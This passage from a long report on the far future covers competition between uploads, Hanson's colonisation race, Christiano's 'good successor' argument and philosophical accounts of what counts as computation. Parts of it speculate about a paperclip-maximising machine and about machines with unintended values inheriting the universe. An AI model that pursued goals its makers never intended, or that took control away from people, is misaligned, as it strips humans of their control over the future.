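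The machine could also turn its guards into paperclips. If they take up one-millionth of the matter, they are worth keeping only while they prevent an expected loss of more than one-millionth of the paperclips. Once the danger fell below that level, the machine would do better to convert most of them. If protons last at least 10³⁴ years, a busy period of 10¹¹ years would be at most about one part in 10²³ of the whole future. This future would be trivial to someone who judges it by its typical moment, but perhaps not to someone who counts all the thinking that ever happens in it.

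The same reasoning applies to a machine that protects a number, though it may need far less territory. A small, well-hidden memory could be safer than an empire with many borders. If so, the machine might do only enough science to hide well, and the future would contain little computing of any kind.

### An order that repeats itself

A society could also make its way of life permanent. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how machines that can do almost all human work might make this possible. Books decay, and people die and leave decisions to successors who disagree with them, but machines could store a detailed account of a society's values, correct errors in it, and go back to an earlier copy if their own goals drifted.

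Bostrom considers a stricter version, in which a society bans experiments, personal enhancement and any reorganisation because it fears that new kinds of people might take over. He calls this a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself. He also doubts that it would work, since some of the original population might already have the traits the society wants to keep out.

Physics wouldn't force such a society to repeat itself; it would do so only because of its rules. A computer with fixed rules and no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same loop for ever. But even a memory of a few hundred bits has far more possible states than a civilisation could work through before it ran out of energy.

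Stable values don't require a repetitive life either. A constitution could last for a billion years and protect people's freedom to write new music. Bostrom points out that a singleton could allow experiments and step in only if one threatened its basic laws. Some people would also welcome repetition. If a copied experience is worth as much as the original, using a galaxy's resources to run the best possible day again and again might be extremely valuable.

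### The mindless outsourcers

The most disturbing possibility is Bostrom's society without conscious beings. He describes how ordinary economic choices could lead to it.

The process begins with uploading. Technicians freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices, scan them, and reconstruct the network of neurons as a program. Some uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules, such as those for arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different people. Modules that follow a shared standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and become more common.

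Uploaded people then start to hire modules instead of using their own abilities. One does their accounts and another puts their thoughts into words. Eventually an executive module examines their goals and runs their lives. People who insist on doing all this themselves may enjoy it, but they are less productive than their rivals and can afford fewer copies of themselves.

Even a small disadvantage matters when copying is fast. If one upload in a million outsources everything, and this group grows by 1 per cent more per generation than everyone else, the two groups will be equal in size after about 1,400 generations. If copying takes a day, that is less than four years. Settling space can't relieve the pressure for long, because the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while unrestricted copying grows the population exponentially.

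The resulting society may contain individual modules, vast colonies of modules, and structures more intelligent than any person. Bostrom compares them to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for human beings. Nobody supposes that a company feels any pain beyond what its staff feel. If unconscious modules replace the staff, the company may become more productive, but nobody is left to benefit from it. Bostrom calls the result an uninhabited society. He thinks a mind on silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons, so this society would be a disaster only because none of its machines was conscious.

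Conscious minds might lose the competition without dying out, keeping their original property and even their numbers while unconscious rivals took everything else. Bostrom considers this a disaster too, because the resources the rivals took could have supported worthwhile lives. It would still be much better for the survivors than extinction.

### All work and no play

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but no longer do anything that makes being conscious worthwhile. People value friendship, jokes, sport, art and conversation partly because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the most successful workers might instead do dull, repetitive work without a break, "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

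Play might survive because it shows off ability. A peacock's large tail is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy bird can bear the burden of growing one. Singing well or throwing an expensive party may work in a similar way. If advanced beings needed to impress one another, they might still make music.

Bostrom doubts that this is much protection. Many displays exist to attract mates, but uploads could reproduce by copying. Advanced beings might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Banks already trust financial records more than expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make display unnecessary. Some displays also aren't worth saving. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and a future contest might be equally wasteful.

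### Would competition really go that far?

One reply is that minds may be hard to split into separate modules. A language module might work well only with the particular memory and judgement that developed alongside it, so the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it, because human minds are shaped partly by the limits of neurons.

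The blogger Peter McCluskey argues that much depends on whether people lose what they value in one step or in many tiny ones. If a single change to a mind would remove consciousness, and everyone could see that it did, few people would accept it. If many did accept it as soon as it became profitable, he would take this as evidence that they valued consciousness less than they had claimed. This second point is weaker, because a small minority who didn't care could multiply until they outnumbered everyone else.

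He finds gradual loss harder to deal with. Someone might give up a millionth of what they value about themselves to double the rest, and then face the same offer again. But after 195 such trades, one mind would have become 3 × 10⁵⁸ copies, as many as the lives that Bostrom's 10⁸⁵ operations could support, and lost only about 0.02 per cent of what it valued. The danger comes when competition makes people give up a millionth of themselves many millions of times, each time for a tiny advantage.

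McCluskey is less worried about endless work, because engineers could design minds that enjoy it and the need for it may end. Once a civilisation has turned the matter around it into efficient computers and sent out its probes, it has little left to work for and can use its resources for fun. This won't happen if the civilisation must constantly defend itself, though he guesses that would be necessary only along a few borders between very different civilisations. It also won't happen if the desire for fun disappears before there is time for it.

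He also suggests that a society might tolerate rule-breakers until they made up about 1 per cent of the population and then suppress them. With the 1 per cent advantage in the earlier example, the rule-breakers would need about another 460 generations to reach half the population. The society would have about 460 years to suppress them if a generation takes a year, but only 15 months if it takes a day.

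The uninhabited society also assumes that minds could do all useful work without being conscious, which nobody has established. Consciousness evolved, so it may do something useful, such as helping an animal keep track of its own state or check its own reasoning. If being conscious just is doing that kind of processing, any machine that did it would be conscious, and competition would preserve the trait. But evolution had only neurons to work with, and engineers might find ways to do the same work without the experience, just as they built aeroplanes that fly without flapping their wings. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which is right. He argues only that we can't count on competition to keep conscious minds in existence, and the uncertainty is enough to support that conclusion.

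### Burning the cosmic commons

Competition could also waste resources between the stars. Hanson modelled a wave of settlers who travel in "seeds" from one "oasis", such as a star system, to the next. Each colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Let R be the resources that a colony has gathered, after paying for a launcher, C the cost of each seed, and A the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. The number of successful new colonies it can expect to found is then

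G = R/(CA).

At the very front of the wave, G, the number of new colonies each colony can expect to found, must be 1. If a colony could expect to found ten, it could instead send out its seeds sooner, with fewer resources, or send them further. As long as it still founded more than one, its descendants would multiply while moving ahead of everyone else, and become the new front. This can continue until the fastest settlers only just replace themselves.

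Whoever can sustain the highest average speed will therefore hold the front, and using resources for anything else is a handicap. Tougher seeds are a great advantage there. If the risk per light year is constant and only one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, then one in a million would survive at half the risk, and one in a thousand at a quarter. A colony would gain by using up to a million times as many resources to make a seed that faced half the risk.

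Settlers who fall behind hurry to catch up, rather than stop to build something better, if they have inherited their ancestors' preferences, and almost everyone leaves each oasis in the main departure. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The settlers use resources that support fast growth to gain speed, and leave those that would take longer to develop, possibly including most starlight. They would compute little beyond what they need to navigate, mine and build seeds.

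The model assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. It also assumes that colonies make their own decisions, and that their values differ or change enough for selection to work on them. Finally, it assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the wave has been spreading long enough for the fastest strategy to win. Hanson says these assumptions are commonly considered but are not the only reasonable ones. He left out slower waves that might follow with different values, and suggested that later work study property rights and agreements between colonies. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

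### Why patience might not lose

Settlers who want good lives could race as hard as anyone else and postpone living well until there was nothing left to win. The instructions to change their behaviour later would add very little to a probe that already needed a large store of technical knowledge. If the extra load slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The reachable universe is finite, so the race would end before such a small handicap became decisive.

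The number of generations matters because the effects of selection compound. If one line of colonies produces 1 per cent more successful daughters per generation than another, it will be only about 10 per cent larger after ten generations, but about 21,000 times larger after a thousand. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, so selection has many generations in which to act. If probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, there will be few generations, and the starting values are much more likely to survive.

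Sandberg also found that burning more fuel soon brings little extra speed. Suppose settlers build a fraction f of their resources into probes and convert the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. Their speed is then

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. With f at 60 per cent, the probes travel at 80 per cent of light speed. At 10 per cent they reach 99.5 per cent of it, and at 1 per cent they reach 99.995 per cent. Dust and radiation may impose a lower limit. Sandberg concluded that speed would use up only a small part of what settlers could reach.

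He also found that pausing can help a group arrive sooner. In one example, a hasty group crosses 200 light years in 240 years. A rival with slower probes would need about 360 years, but it arrives in 214 by first gathering resources nearby and then launching faster probes.

Sandberg's analysis gives good reason to doubt that a race must consume most of the universe, but it doesn't rule out waste. Rivals already at top speed might keep launching extra probes, each with a small chance of arriving first. He also assumed that nobody can gain by seizing a settled system. He warned that settlers need good ground rules before they lose contact with one another, because nobody can enforce new ones afterwards.

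### Who could stop the competition

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although nobody had decided that the whole world should farm.

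Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong agreements between many parties, and a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a community ignore its more productive neighbours. If the competition is inevitable without any of these, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives each an even chance of failing, assuming the previous ones have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. Assadi doesn't endorse particular numbers, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the risk must be very confident that at least one safeguard will exist. He also leaves open whether an unchosen future would be bad.

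A community can defend only what it already holds, so faster rivals could still take the unclaimed stars. Bostrom therefore thinks that if competition does lead towards unconscious or joyless societies, only a singleton could control the process. A single country that protected conscious minds at the expense of productivity would fall behind its rivals, but a singleton has no rivals. It could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds, which would cost less than a ban. It could also delay settling space until it knew how to build probes that would obey its basic laws and make their descendants obey them too.

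A free market might not preserve conscious minds even if everyone wanted them to survive. One person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each would be tempted to leave it to others to contribute. But a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny, as Bostrom acknowledges, and it might lock in bad values as easily as good ones.

### Whose interest counts?

Calling a future worthless assumes a standard of worth, and the beings who live in that future may have a different one. In 2018 Paul Christiano argued that a future run by machines with values their makers never intended could still have moral worth. He called such a machine a good successor if he would rather hand the world to it than take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of a machine that does what people want.

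When pressed, he guessed that if unintended machines flourished, they might recover about 25 per cent of the value that people would lose by building them. If extinction scores 0 and the intended future scores 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, while the average unintended machine is worth about 0.25. By his figures, most such machines would probably fall far short of being good successors. But the average could also be 0.25 because a quarter of them are excellent and the rest are worthless, so he wanted people to find out which machines belong in each group.

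Christiano's argument began with the golden rule. Most people would think it wrong to ruin the inhabitants of another planet just because we could. If we would want a civilisation that arose much as ours did to treat us generously, we have some reason to do the same for it. He then imagined running evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, and giving that civilisation control of the real world. If every civilisation did this, each would lose its own world but gain one elsewhere. To exclude those that would take a world without giving one up, the simulators would first test whether the simulated people would be equally generous. Christiano called this plan insane, but used it to argue that at least some successors with values nobody chose could deserve our trust.

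The simulated people would have evolved, lived in groups and learned to cooperate, as we did. A machine built to do a job might have nothing like that history. Christiano warned against picturing such machines as our children, and suggested it was just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of profit.

The question also remains open if the machine is conscious. A conscious machine deserves decent treatment, but it might still fill the galaxies with unconscious objects. If conscious beings existed only as a by-product of its plans, nobody would be trying to make their lives go well. A machine indifferent to suffering might create enormous numbers of miserable workers, which many people would consider worse than extinction. Appearances would be poor evidence of consciousness, since a company could design a machine to win sympathy whether or not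 it felt anything.

We have to approve of alien values to call them good, so they can't be completely alien. Some critics say this makes the argument circular, but the approval can be quite general. Someone who finds stamps boring can still be glad that a collector loves them. We might likewise value the joy or friendship of beings whose activities we found pointless, while seeing no value in a universe of paperclips that nobody enjoyed.

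Christiano himself preferred to keep control if possible. People who keep control can study the question for longer and hand over the stars later, but a civilisation that gives them to the wrong successor may never get them back.

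## What makes a physical process a computation?

If people in the far future live as programs, whether a piece of matter contains anyone may depend on whether it computes. A program is an abstract set of states with rules for moving from one to the next. A piece of matter implements a program when its atoms are related to those states and rules in a way that counts as running it. On the loosest account of that relation, every rock already runs every program. If that account were right, a civilisation would gain nothing by building computers, and it would make no sense to ask how many digital lives a star could support.

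Meteorologists have good computer models of storms, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) points out, it doesn't follow that a storm is computing. So being easy to simulate isn't enough to make a process a computation, and philosophers disagree about what else is required.

### A rock that runs every program

The simplest answer, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam sketched in 1960, is that a system runs a program as long as someone can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the physical changes mirror the changes in the program.

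As a rock warms in the morning sun, it passes through four states, s₁ to s₄, at 10, 11, 12 and 13 °C. If s₁ and s₃ stand for A, and s₂ and s₄ stand for B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B. On the simple mapping account, it is therefore running a two-state machine that alternates between A and B, like a flashing light. Nothing about the rock favours this machine over others. If s₁ and s₄ stand for X, s₂ for Y and s₃ for Z, the rock goes through X, Y, Z, X, so it is also running a machine that cycles through three states.

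In 1988 Putnam extended the trick to every program with a finite number of states and no input or output. Chalmers sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). It assumes that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from outside keeps altering it. Each new physical state can therefore be labelled as the next step of the program. Programs with inputs and outputs are harder to match, because the object must at least produce the right outputs. But a simulated world sealed off from the outside has neither, so the argument applies to it in full.

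If a computer updates a digital mind a thousand times a second, a life of 100 years is a sequence of about 3 × 10¹² states. The atoms in a rock vibrate about 10¹³ times a second, so in less than a second the rock passes through enough different arrangements to pair one with each state of that life. The same method can pair the rock's arrangements with a life of constant misery, or with any other life of that length.

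This kind of reasoning is called a triviality argument. If almost every object performs almost every computation, then saying that something computes tells us nothing about it. Putnam used this argument against the idea that having a mind means running the right program. Most of his critics kept that idea and looked for a stricter definition of implementation.

### Does computing depend on an observer?

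Searle (1990) argued in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that, by the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He thought a better definition could probably rule this out, perhaps by requiring causal links between the states. His deeper objection was that computation isn't a physical property at all. A machine contains zeros and ones only because somebody treats its states that way, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it.

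Searle compared computers with carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel but not pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect. Someone could in principle make a computer out of trained pigeons, since only the pattern of their pecking matters. Searle concluded that an interpreter assigns this pattern to the birds.

A single logic gate shows that he is partly right. Take a gate that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the gate computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the gate determines which function it computes, but no way of labelling the two voltages turns it into a gate that ignores its inputs. Physics therefore leaves some freedom in how to describe a computation,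 though far less than the example of the wall suggests.

If computation depended on an observer, explaining a digital civilisation would involve a circularity. Its programs would count as computations only if somebody interpreted them, but the only possible interpreters would be minds that don't exist until the programs run. This isn't a problem for Searle, who denies that running a program is ever enough for having a mind. Anyone who thinks digital minds are possible needs an account of computation that doesn't depend on an interpreter.

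### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers replies to Putnam that a system implementing a program must follow the program's rules reliably, however it came to be in its present state. The rock went from A to B because the sun kept shining, and if a cloud had passed over at 12 °C, the next state might not have been B. The system must also be able to handle situations that never arise, just as a chess program has replies to moves that its opponent doesn't make. Putnam's labels cover only the states that the rock actually passes through, so the rock reproduces only what Chalmers calls a trace, the record of one run.

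A closely related objection comes from causal accounts of computation, which require each physical state to cause the next. The rock doesn't meet this requirement, because the sun, not the rock's earlier temperature, causes it to warm from 10 °C to 11 °C.

Chalmers then found a way round his own objection. Suppose the rock has a watch attached to it, which ticks reliably in any weather, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Consider a program with two separate cycles, one alternating between A and B and the other between C and D. Successive ticks are labelled A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Even if the dial is at 1, the system would have gone from C to D had the dial been at 2, as the program requires. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every program that has no input. A scratch on a rock can serve as the dial, and Chalmers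 thought most objects probably contain both a clock and a dial.

Chalmers's remedy was to require more internal structure. The state of a real program is made up of many variables, not one indivisible label, and each variable changes according to the values of particular others. Chalmers therefore requires the physical system to have a separate part for each component of the program, and these parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A digital mind with a million bits of memory needs a million such parts, and changing any one of them must have the right effects on the rest. Neither a warm rock nor a watch with a scratch beside it has this structure.

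Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, for a limited period, every open system still reproduces the trace of a program's run. This matters if experience depends only on the trace. Suppose a digital mind lives through one day, and an engineer then removes every circuit that the day didn't use and runs the same day again. Each remaining part does exactly what it did before. But by Chalmers's test, the machine no longer implements the program, because it would fail if anything went differently. It seems strange that whether the machine has experiences could depend on circuits that did nothing.

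The example is a problem for tests based on what would have happened, but it doesn't show that the rock computes. The stripped machine's parts still act on one another in the same pattern as before, whereas the rock's successive temperatures are all effects of the sun. Someone who bases the test on actual causes can therefore say that the stripped machine still has experiences and that the rock has none.

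Peter Godfrey-Smith's simpler restriction requires the physical states under one label to resemble each other. A computer treats all voltages near one value as 0 and all those near another as 1, whereas the labels on the rock group 10 °C with 12 °C but leave out 11 °C. This quickly rules out the rock, but Chalmers had already doubted that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings, and the line has to be objective if somebody's existence depends on where it falls.

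### A mapping that does all the work

The philosopher Jack Copeland objected that Putnam's labels come after the fact. Anyone who labels the rock must already have the complete run of the program, whereas a weather bureau buys a computer because it doesn't yet know what the program will produce.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this more exact in his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. He considered the claim that a waterfall plays chess because some mapping turns the movements of its water into good moves. His test compares two chess programs, one that can consult the waterfall and one that can't. If the first is no faster and needs no less memory than the second, the waterfall contributes nothing, and the computation that finds the moves must happen in the mapping.

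The warm rock fails the same test. Someone could label its last state with the factors of a 600-digit number, but only after finding the factors by other means, and the label wouldn't help to factor the next number. The users of a real computer decide in advance which voltages mean 0 and 1, and the same short rule works for every problem. To match a century-long life to the rock's vibrations, the labeller would need a list of about 3 × 10¹² entries, and that list would contain the entire life before anyone looked at the rock.

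Aaronson's test of whether a machine saves work is most natural when somebody wants an answer. A digital mind living in a sealed machine isn't solving a problem for anyone, but the test can still show whether the structure of its life is in the matter or in the list of labels. The test doesn't give a sharp boundary, because the amount of work in a mapping is a matter of degree. For a very small program, the labelling may involve about as much work as the machine does.

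### Functions, meanings and users

This report started with a working definition of computation as the rule-governed change of states that stand for something. Many philosophers of mind agree that computation requires representation, which excludes the rock as long as its temperatures don't represent anything. But the mathematical theory of computation doesn't deal with meaning. A machine that sorts strings of letters into alphabetical order is computing even if the strings are nonsense.

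For this reason, Piccinini (2018) argues in *Physical Computation* that computation doesn't require representation. On his account, a computer is a mechanism, an organised set of parts that each have a job, and the job of the whole is to transform its states according to a rule. The rule can't depend on what the parts are made of. A stomach is a mechanism with a job, but its job depends on particular chemicals, so it isn't a computer. An adding machine can use cogs, water or electric currents, as long as their states differ from one another in the right ways. The rock isn't even a mechanism, because none of its parts has a job.

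Piccinini's account has the advantage of allowing for mistakes. If a worn calculator displays 5 for 2 + 2, it has malfunctioned on his account, whereas a purely causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other function. The distinction would matter for machines that run for billions of years and slowly go wrong.

The weakness of this view is that it has to explain where jobs come from. Designers give them to machines, and natural selection arguably gives them to organs. But if chance produced an exact copy of a working computer, the copy would have no designer or ancestors. Someone who ties jobs to history would have to say that the copy doesn't compute, even though its atoms behave exactly as the original's do.

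In *When does a physical system compute?* (2014), Clare Horsman, Susan Stepney, Rob Wagner and Viv Kendon argue that a physical system computes only when a user computes with it. The user encodes an abstract problem in the state of a device, lets physics change the device, and decodes the final state as the answer. The user must also have a good enough theory of the device to trust the result. Horsman and her colleagues contrast this with an experiment, in which a physicist watches a rock warm up to test a theory of heat. Someone using a computer takes the theory of the device for granted and wants the answer to a sum. Nobody encodes or decodes anything in the warm rock, so it computes nothing. The user need not be a person, and can be part of the same system, as when a robot's controller uses its own processor.

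A living thing might give its own physical states meaning, without an outside interpreter. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) treats computation as physical processes that act on information represented by states of matter, and includes living cells and Dyson structures. It draws on work by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who define meaningful information as what a system knows about its surroundings that helps it to survive. If scrambling the link between the chemicals inside a bacterium and the food around it would make the bacterium die sooner, those chemicals carried meaningful information. A far-future machine that monitored its surroundings and repaired itself would pass this test, but a rock would not. The test also excludes a computer that plays chess without a user and does nothing to keep itself going, so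 it works better as a test of meaning than of computation.

### Matching the information

Neal Anderson and Piccinini returned to mappings in 2024, with stricter conditions. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, lists four criteria from their book:

- **S:** Physical states of the system map onto states of the computation, and the system's lawful behaviour generates the steps of the computation.
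- **P:** Every step of the computation corresponds to a lawful physical change.
- **PCE** (physical-computational equivalence): The physical states carry the same amount of information as the computational states to which they correspond.
- **U:** An agent could use the system for a computational purpose.

A description that meets only the first two criteria is weak, one that also meets PCE is robust, and one that meets all four is strong. Ordinary electronic computers are strong cases. Kersten's review first presents all four as the minimum for a physical computer, but the formal definition it later reports leaves out U, so by that definition a machine can compute even if nobody can use it.

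PCE excludes the rock because the rock's four states carry two bits of information about how far the run has got, while the machine's two states carry only one. Knowing that the machine is in A doesn't settle whether this is the first step or the third, whereas knowing that the rock is in s₃ shows that it is the third. The atoms of a real memory chip also have countless arrangements that all count as 1, but the differences between them give no further information about the course of the computation.

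The same criterion deals with the clock and the dial. A watch hand records the exact step in the run, including everything the program is supposed to have forgotten. Anderson and Piccinini conclude, according to Kersten, that an argument of this kind gives only a weak description. Their account has the advantage that it does not depend on who built the system or why. However, it does depend on which physical differences are chosen to count as states, so some of the old dispute about groupings may return.

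### Is the whole universe a computer?

Lloyd's most controversial reading of his 10¹²⁰ operations was that the universe is a computer that has performed them. Some physicists go further and hold that the world is fundamentally computational. Konrad Zuse and Edward Fredkin suggested that it is a giant cellular automaton, a grid of cells, each of which changes state according to the states of its neighbours. According to the encyclopedia, there is little positive evidence for this. The quantum version, in which the universe processes quantum bits, fits the evidence better, but it may only restate quantum mechanics in different words.

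If every physical change is an operation, Lloyd's total is a count of physical changes and his third reading is correct by definition. The total is then no evidence that the universe has calculated anything in the sense that a laptop does. Anderson and Piccinini object that this usage erases the difference between a simulator and what it simulates. That difference matters here because a civilisation that simulates a storm has a use for the result, while a real storm serves no such purpose.

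Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of Mathematica, uses one of the loosest definitions of computation. In Scientific American's *A World Run with Code*, he describes it as what happens when you follow rules. His favourite example is rule 30, a cellular automaton with a single row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes the opposite of its left-hand neighbour's colour if the cell itself or its right-hand neighbour is black. Otherwise, it copies its left-hand neighbour. Starting from one black cell, with 1 for black, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. Further down, much of the pattern looks random, and Mathematica used it for many years to generate random numbers.

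Wolfram drew his principle of computational equivalence from many experiments of this sort. He claims that, above a very low threshold, all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. He applies this to brains, weather and civilisations. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he imagines a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns on another planet, and argues that these are as computationally sophisticated as everything people and their machines do on Earth.

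Wolfram (2010), in *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, pictures a civilisation that has become entirely digital and runs on the motions of atoms and electrons in a lump of material. He says that no abstract computational test could tell this lump from an ordinary one, and that the difference is the "thread of history" that connects it to us. *A New Kind of Science* similarly says that the electrons in an ordinary piece of rock may, in a fundamental sense, be doing no less than a future machine that runs human thought.

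### What is proved, and what isn't

A universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting state and enough memory. Proofs about very simple systems support Wolfram's claim that universality doesn't require elaborate machinery. Matthew Cook proved that a cellular automaton called rule 110, which is no more complicated than rule 30, is universal. Wolfram (2009), in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?*, cites Alex Smith's proof for a Turing machine (an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with only two internal states and three symbols.

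Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is a conjecture. He writes of "increasing evidence" for it, and rule 30 still has no accepted proof of universality. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some problems are easier than predicting a universal machine, yet no computer can solve them. A process that embodied one of these problems would be neither simple nor universal. The known examples are contrived, so the principle could still hold if such processes are rare in nature.

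Even if the principle is true, the conclusion about the lump doesn't follow, because a system that could run any program isn't necessarily running a particular one. Two identical laptops are equally powerful even when one is calculating a tax bill and the other is playing a film. Universality also depends on the starting state. Cook's proof requires a carefully arranged pattern in the cells, and Smith's requires an infinite, non-repeating pattern on the tape. An ordinary rock meets neither condition, since nobody has arranged its electrons and its memory is limited.

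Wolfram allows that the details of the inhabited lump are special, "at least to us". The dispute is over whether they objectively distinguish the lump or are special only because they interest us. Suppose a natural process happened to produce an exact copy of the inhabited lump, with no historical connection to anyone. If structure is what matters, as Chalmers argues, the copy runs the same minds as the original and an ordinary lump runs none. On Wolfram's view, only its history set the original apart, and the copy lacks that history. Chalmers's answer is more convincing, at least to anyone who believes a program can have experiences, because the people in the copy would feel exactly as the originals do. Wolfram's principle may show that sophistication doesn't distinguish a civilisation from a rock, but it doesn't rule out other differences in their present behaviour.

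### An abandoned machine, an unreadable process and a star

Whether a process counts as computation can depend on the account chosen, as three cases show. In the first, a computer built by an extinct civilisation still runs, although nobody sends it problems or reads its results. In the second, a process follows a program that nobody can identify. The third is an ordinary star with nothing built around it.

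| Account | Abandoned machine | Process nobody can decode | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Computes almost everything | Computes almost everything | Computes almost everything |
| Searle | Only if an observer treats it as computing | Only if an observer treats it as computing | Only if an observer treats it as computing |
| Chalmers | Yes, because its structure is unchanged | Yes, if it has the right structure | Only what its own causal structure amounts to |
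| Piccinini | Yes, if it keeps the job its builders gave it | Yes, if computing is its job | No |
| Horsman and colleagues | No, unless part of it uses the results | No, unless part of it uses the results | No |
| Aaronson | Yes, if reading it is much easier than redoing its work | No, if decoding it means redoing the work | No |
| Anderson and Piccinini | Yes, and strongly if an agent could use it | Yes, but not strongly | No, unless its states carry matching information |
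| Wolfram | Yes | Yes | Yes, and with equal sophistication |

These views disagree about the star less than the table suggests. Chalmers accepts that everything performs some computation, but a star performs only the computations that its moving gas implements, and there is no reason to expect a word processor or a mind among them. Only the simple mapping account implies that every star contains digital people. This is also why a natural star can't count towards the number of lives that a civilisation supports.

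The abandoned machine is harder for accounts based on users. If it runs a simulated city, the people in the city send messages, do sums and act on the answers. They are users, so Horsman and her colleagues could accept that computing happens inside the city. But these users exist only if the machine is already running the simulation, and nobody uses the machine from outside. Their account suits engineering, where people want to know whether a new device is a computer, but it is a poor guide to whether the city has inhabitants.

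Homomorphic encryption already lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it, and only someone with the key can read the result. A civilisation could run a digital mind this way and then destroy the key. An outsider might then need longer than the age of the universe to find the mind, although decoding it would be quick with the key. The result of Aaronson's test therefore depends on whether a short key only has to exist or somebody has to have it. The first reading is better if lives are at stake, because destroying a key on one planet wouldn't stop a mind on another from being in pain.

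If Anderson and Piccinini are right, such a mind would still have to be more than a computation. They hold that computation in the nervous system can help to explain thinking, but that consciousness probably depends on physical qualities that no computational description captures. Kersten thinks their argument moves slightly too quickly past philosophers who hold that consciousness is real but different from what it seems. If the argument is sound, however, the abandoned machine could meet all of Anderson and Piccinini's criteria for computing without anyone in its city being conscious.

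## Could an outsider tell that computing was going on?

A machine could pass every philosophical test for computing without an outsider recognising it as a computer. Distant astronomers can detect only the signals a civilisation sends and the heat it gives off. The most efficient signals look like noise. Heat is much harder to hide, but almost every use of energy produces it, so it would not show that the machine was computing. A visitor could also watch the machine's parts at work, but a machine can be hard to understand even when every part is visible.

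### Messages that look like noise

Compressing a message makes it look random. Suppose a weather station reports sun on half of all days, cloud on a quarter, rain on an eighth and snow on an eighth, and each day's weather is independent of the day before. The simplest code writes these as 00, 01, 10 and 11. About 69 per cent of the bits will then be 0, so an eavesdropper could tell that the signal isn't random.

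A better code uses 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow. It averages only 1.75 bits a day, and each bit is as unpredictable as a fair coin toss. Any remaining pattern would let the sender shorten the message further, so the best possible code leaves none.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked this out for codes in the 1940s. In 2004, Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended the result to light and radio waves. They asked how much information a sender can transmit with a fixed amount of energy. If pᵢ is the probability of sending message i, the average information in a message is

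S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Physicists use the same formula for entropy as engineers use for information. Black-body radiation, the glow that an object gives off because it is warm, has the most entropy for its energy. The most informative transmission therefore has the same spectrum as a warm object, and nobody could tell them apart without the code. The sender's power and the sizes of the two antennas determine the temperature of the object that the transmission resembles. With antennas of one square metre placed a metre apart, one watt could carry up to 1.6 × 10²¹ bits a second.

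This perfect disguise requires a receiver that can measure the direction or position of each arriving photon as well as its energy and timing. Most receivers can't do this, and the best signal for them has a different spectrum, as does the best broadcast to listeners whose locations the sender doesn't know. An astronomer could easily recognise that spectrum, because at low frequencies, halving the frequency cuts the brightness of a warm object to a quarter but hardly changes the brightness of the broadcast. Lachmann and colleagues describe their work as a thought experiment and don't show how to build the ideal transmitter. Their result applies best to a beam between two known stations, which an outsider would be unlikely to intercept.

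A civilisation that wanted strangers to notice it would waste energy on an obvious pattern. Detecting the signal would be only a start. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of searches for signs of alien technology, notes that the field implicitly relies on Shannon's kind of theory, in which communication means getting information through a noisy channel. It cites a classification of six other families of communication theory, including theories of persuasion and of signs. The engineering standard for human computer networks has seven layers, from the physical signal up to the application that uses the data. Someone who recorded an alien signal would have only the bottom layer and would have to work out the rest.

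### A short time on the air

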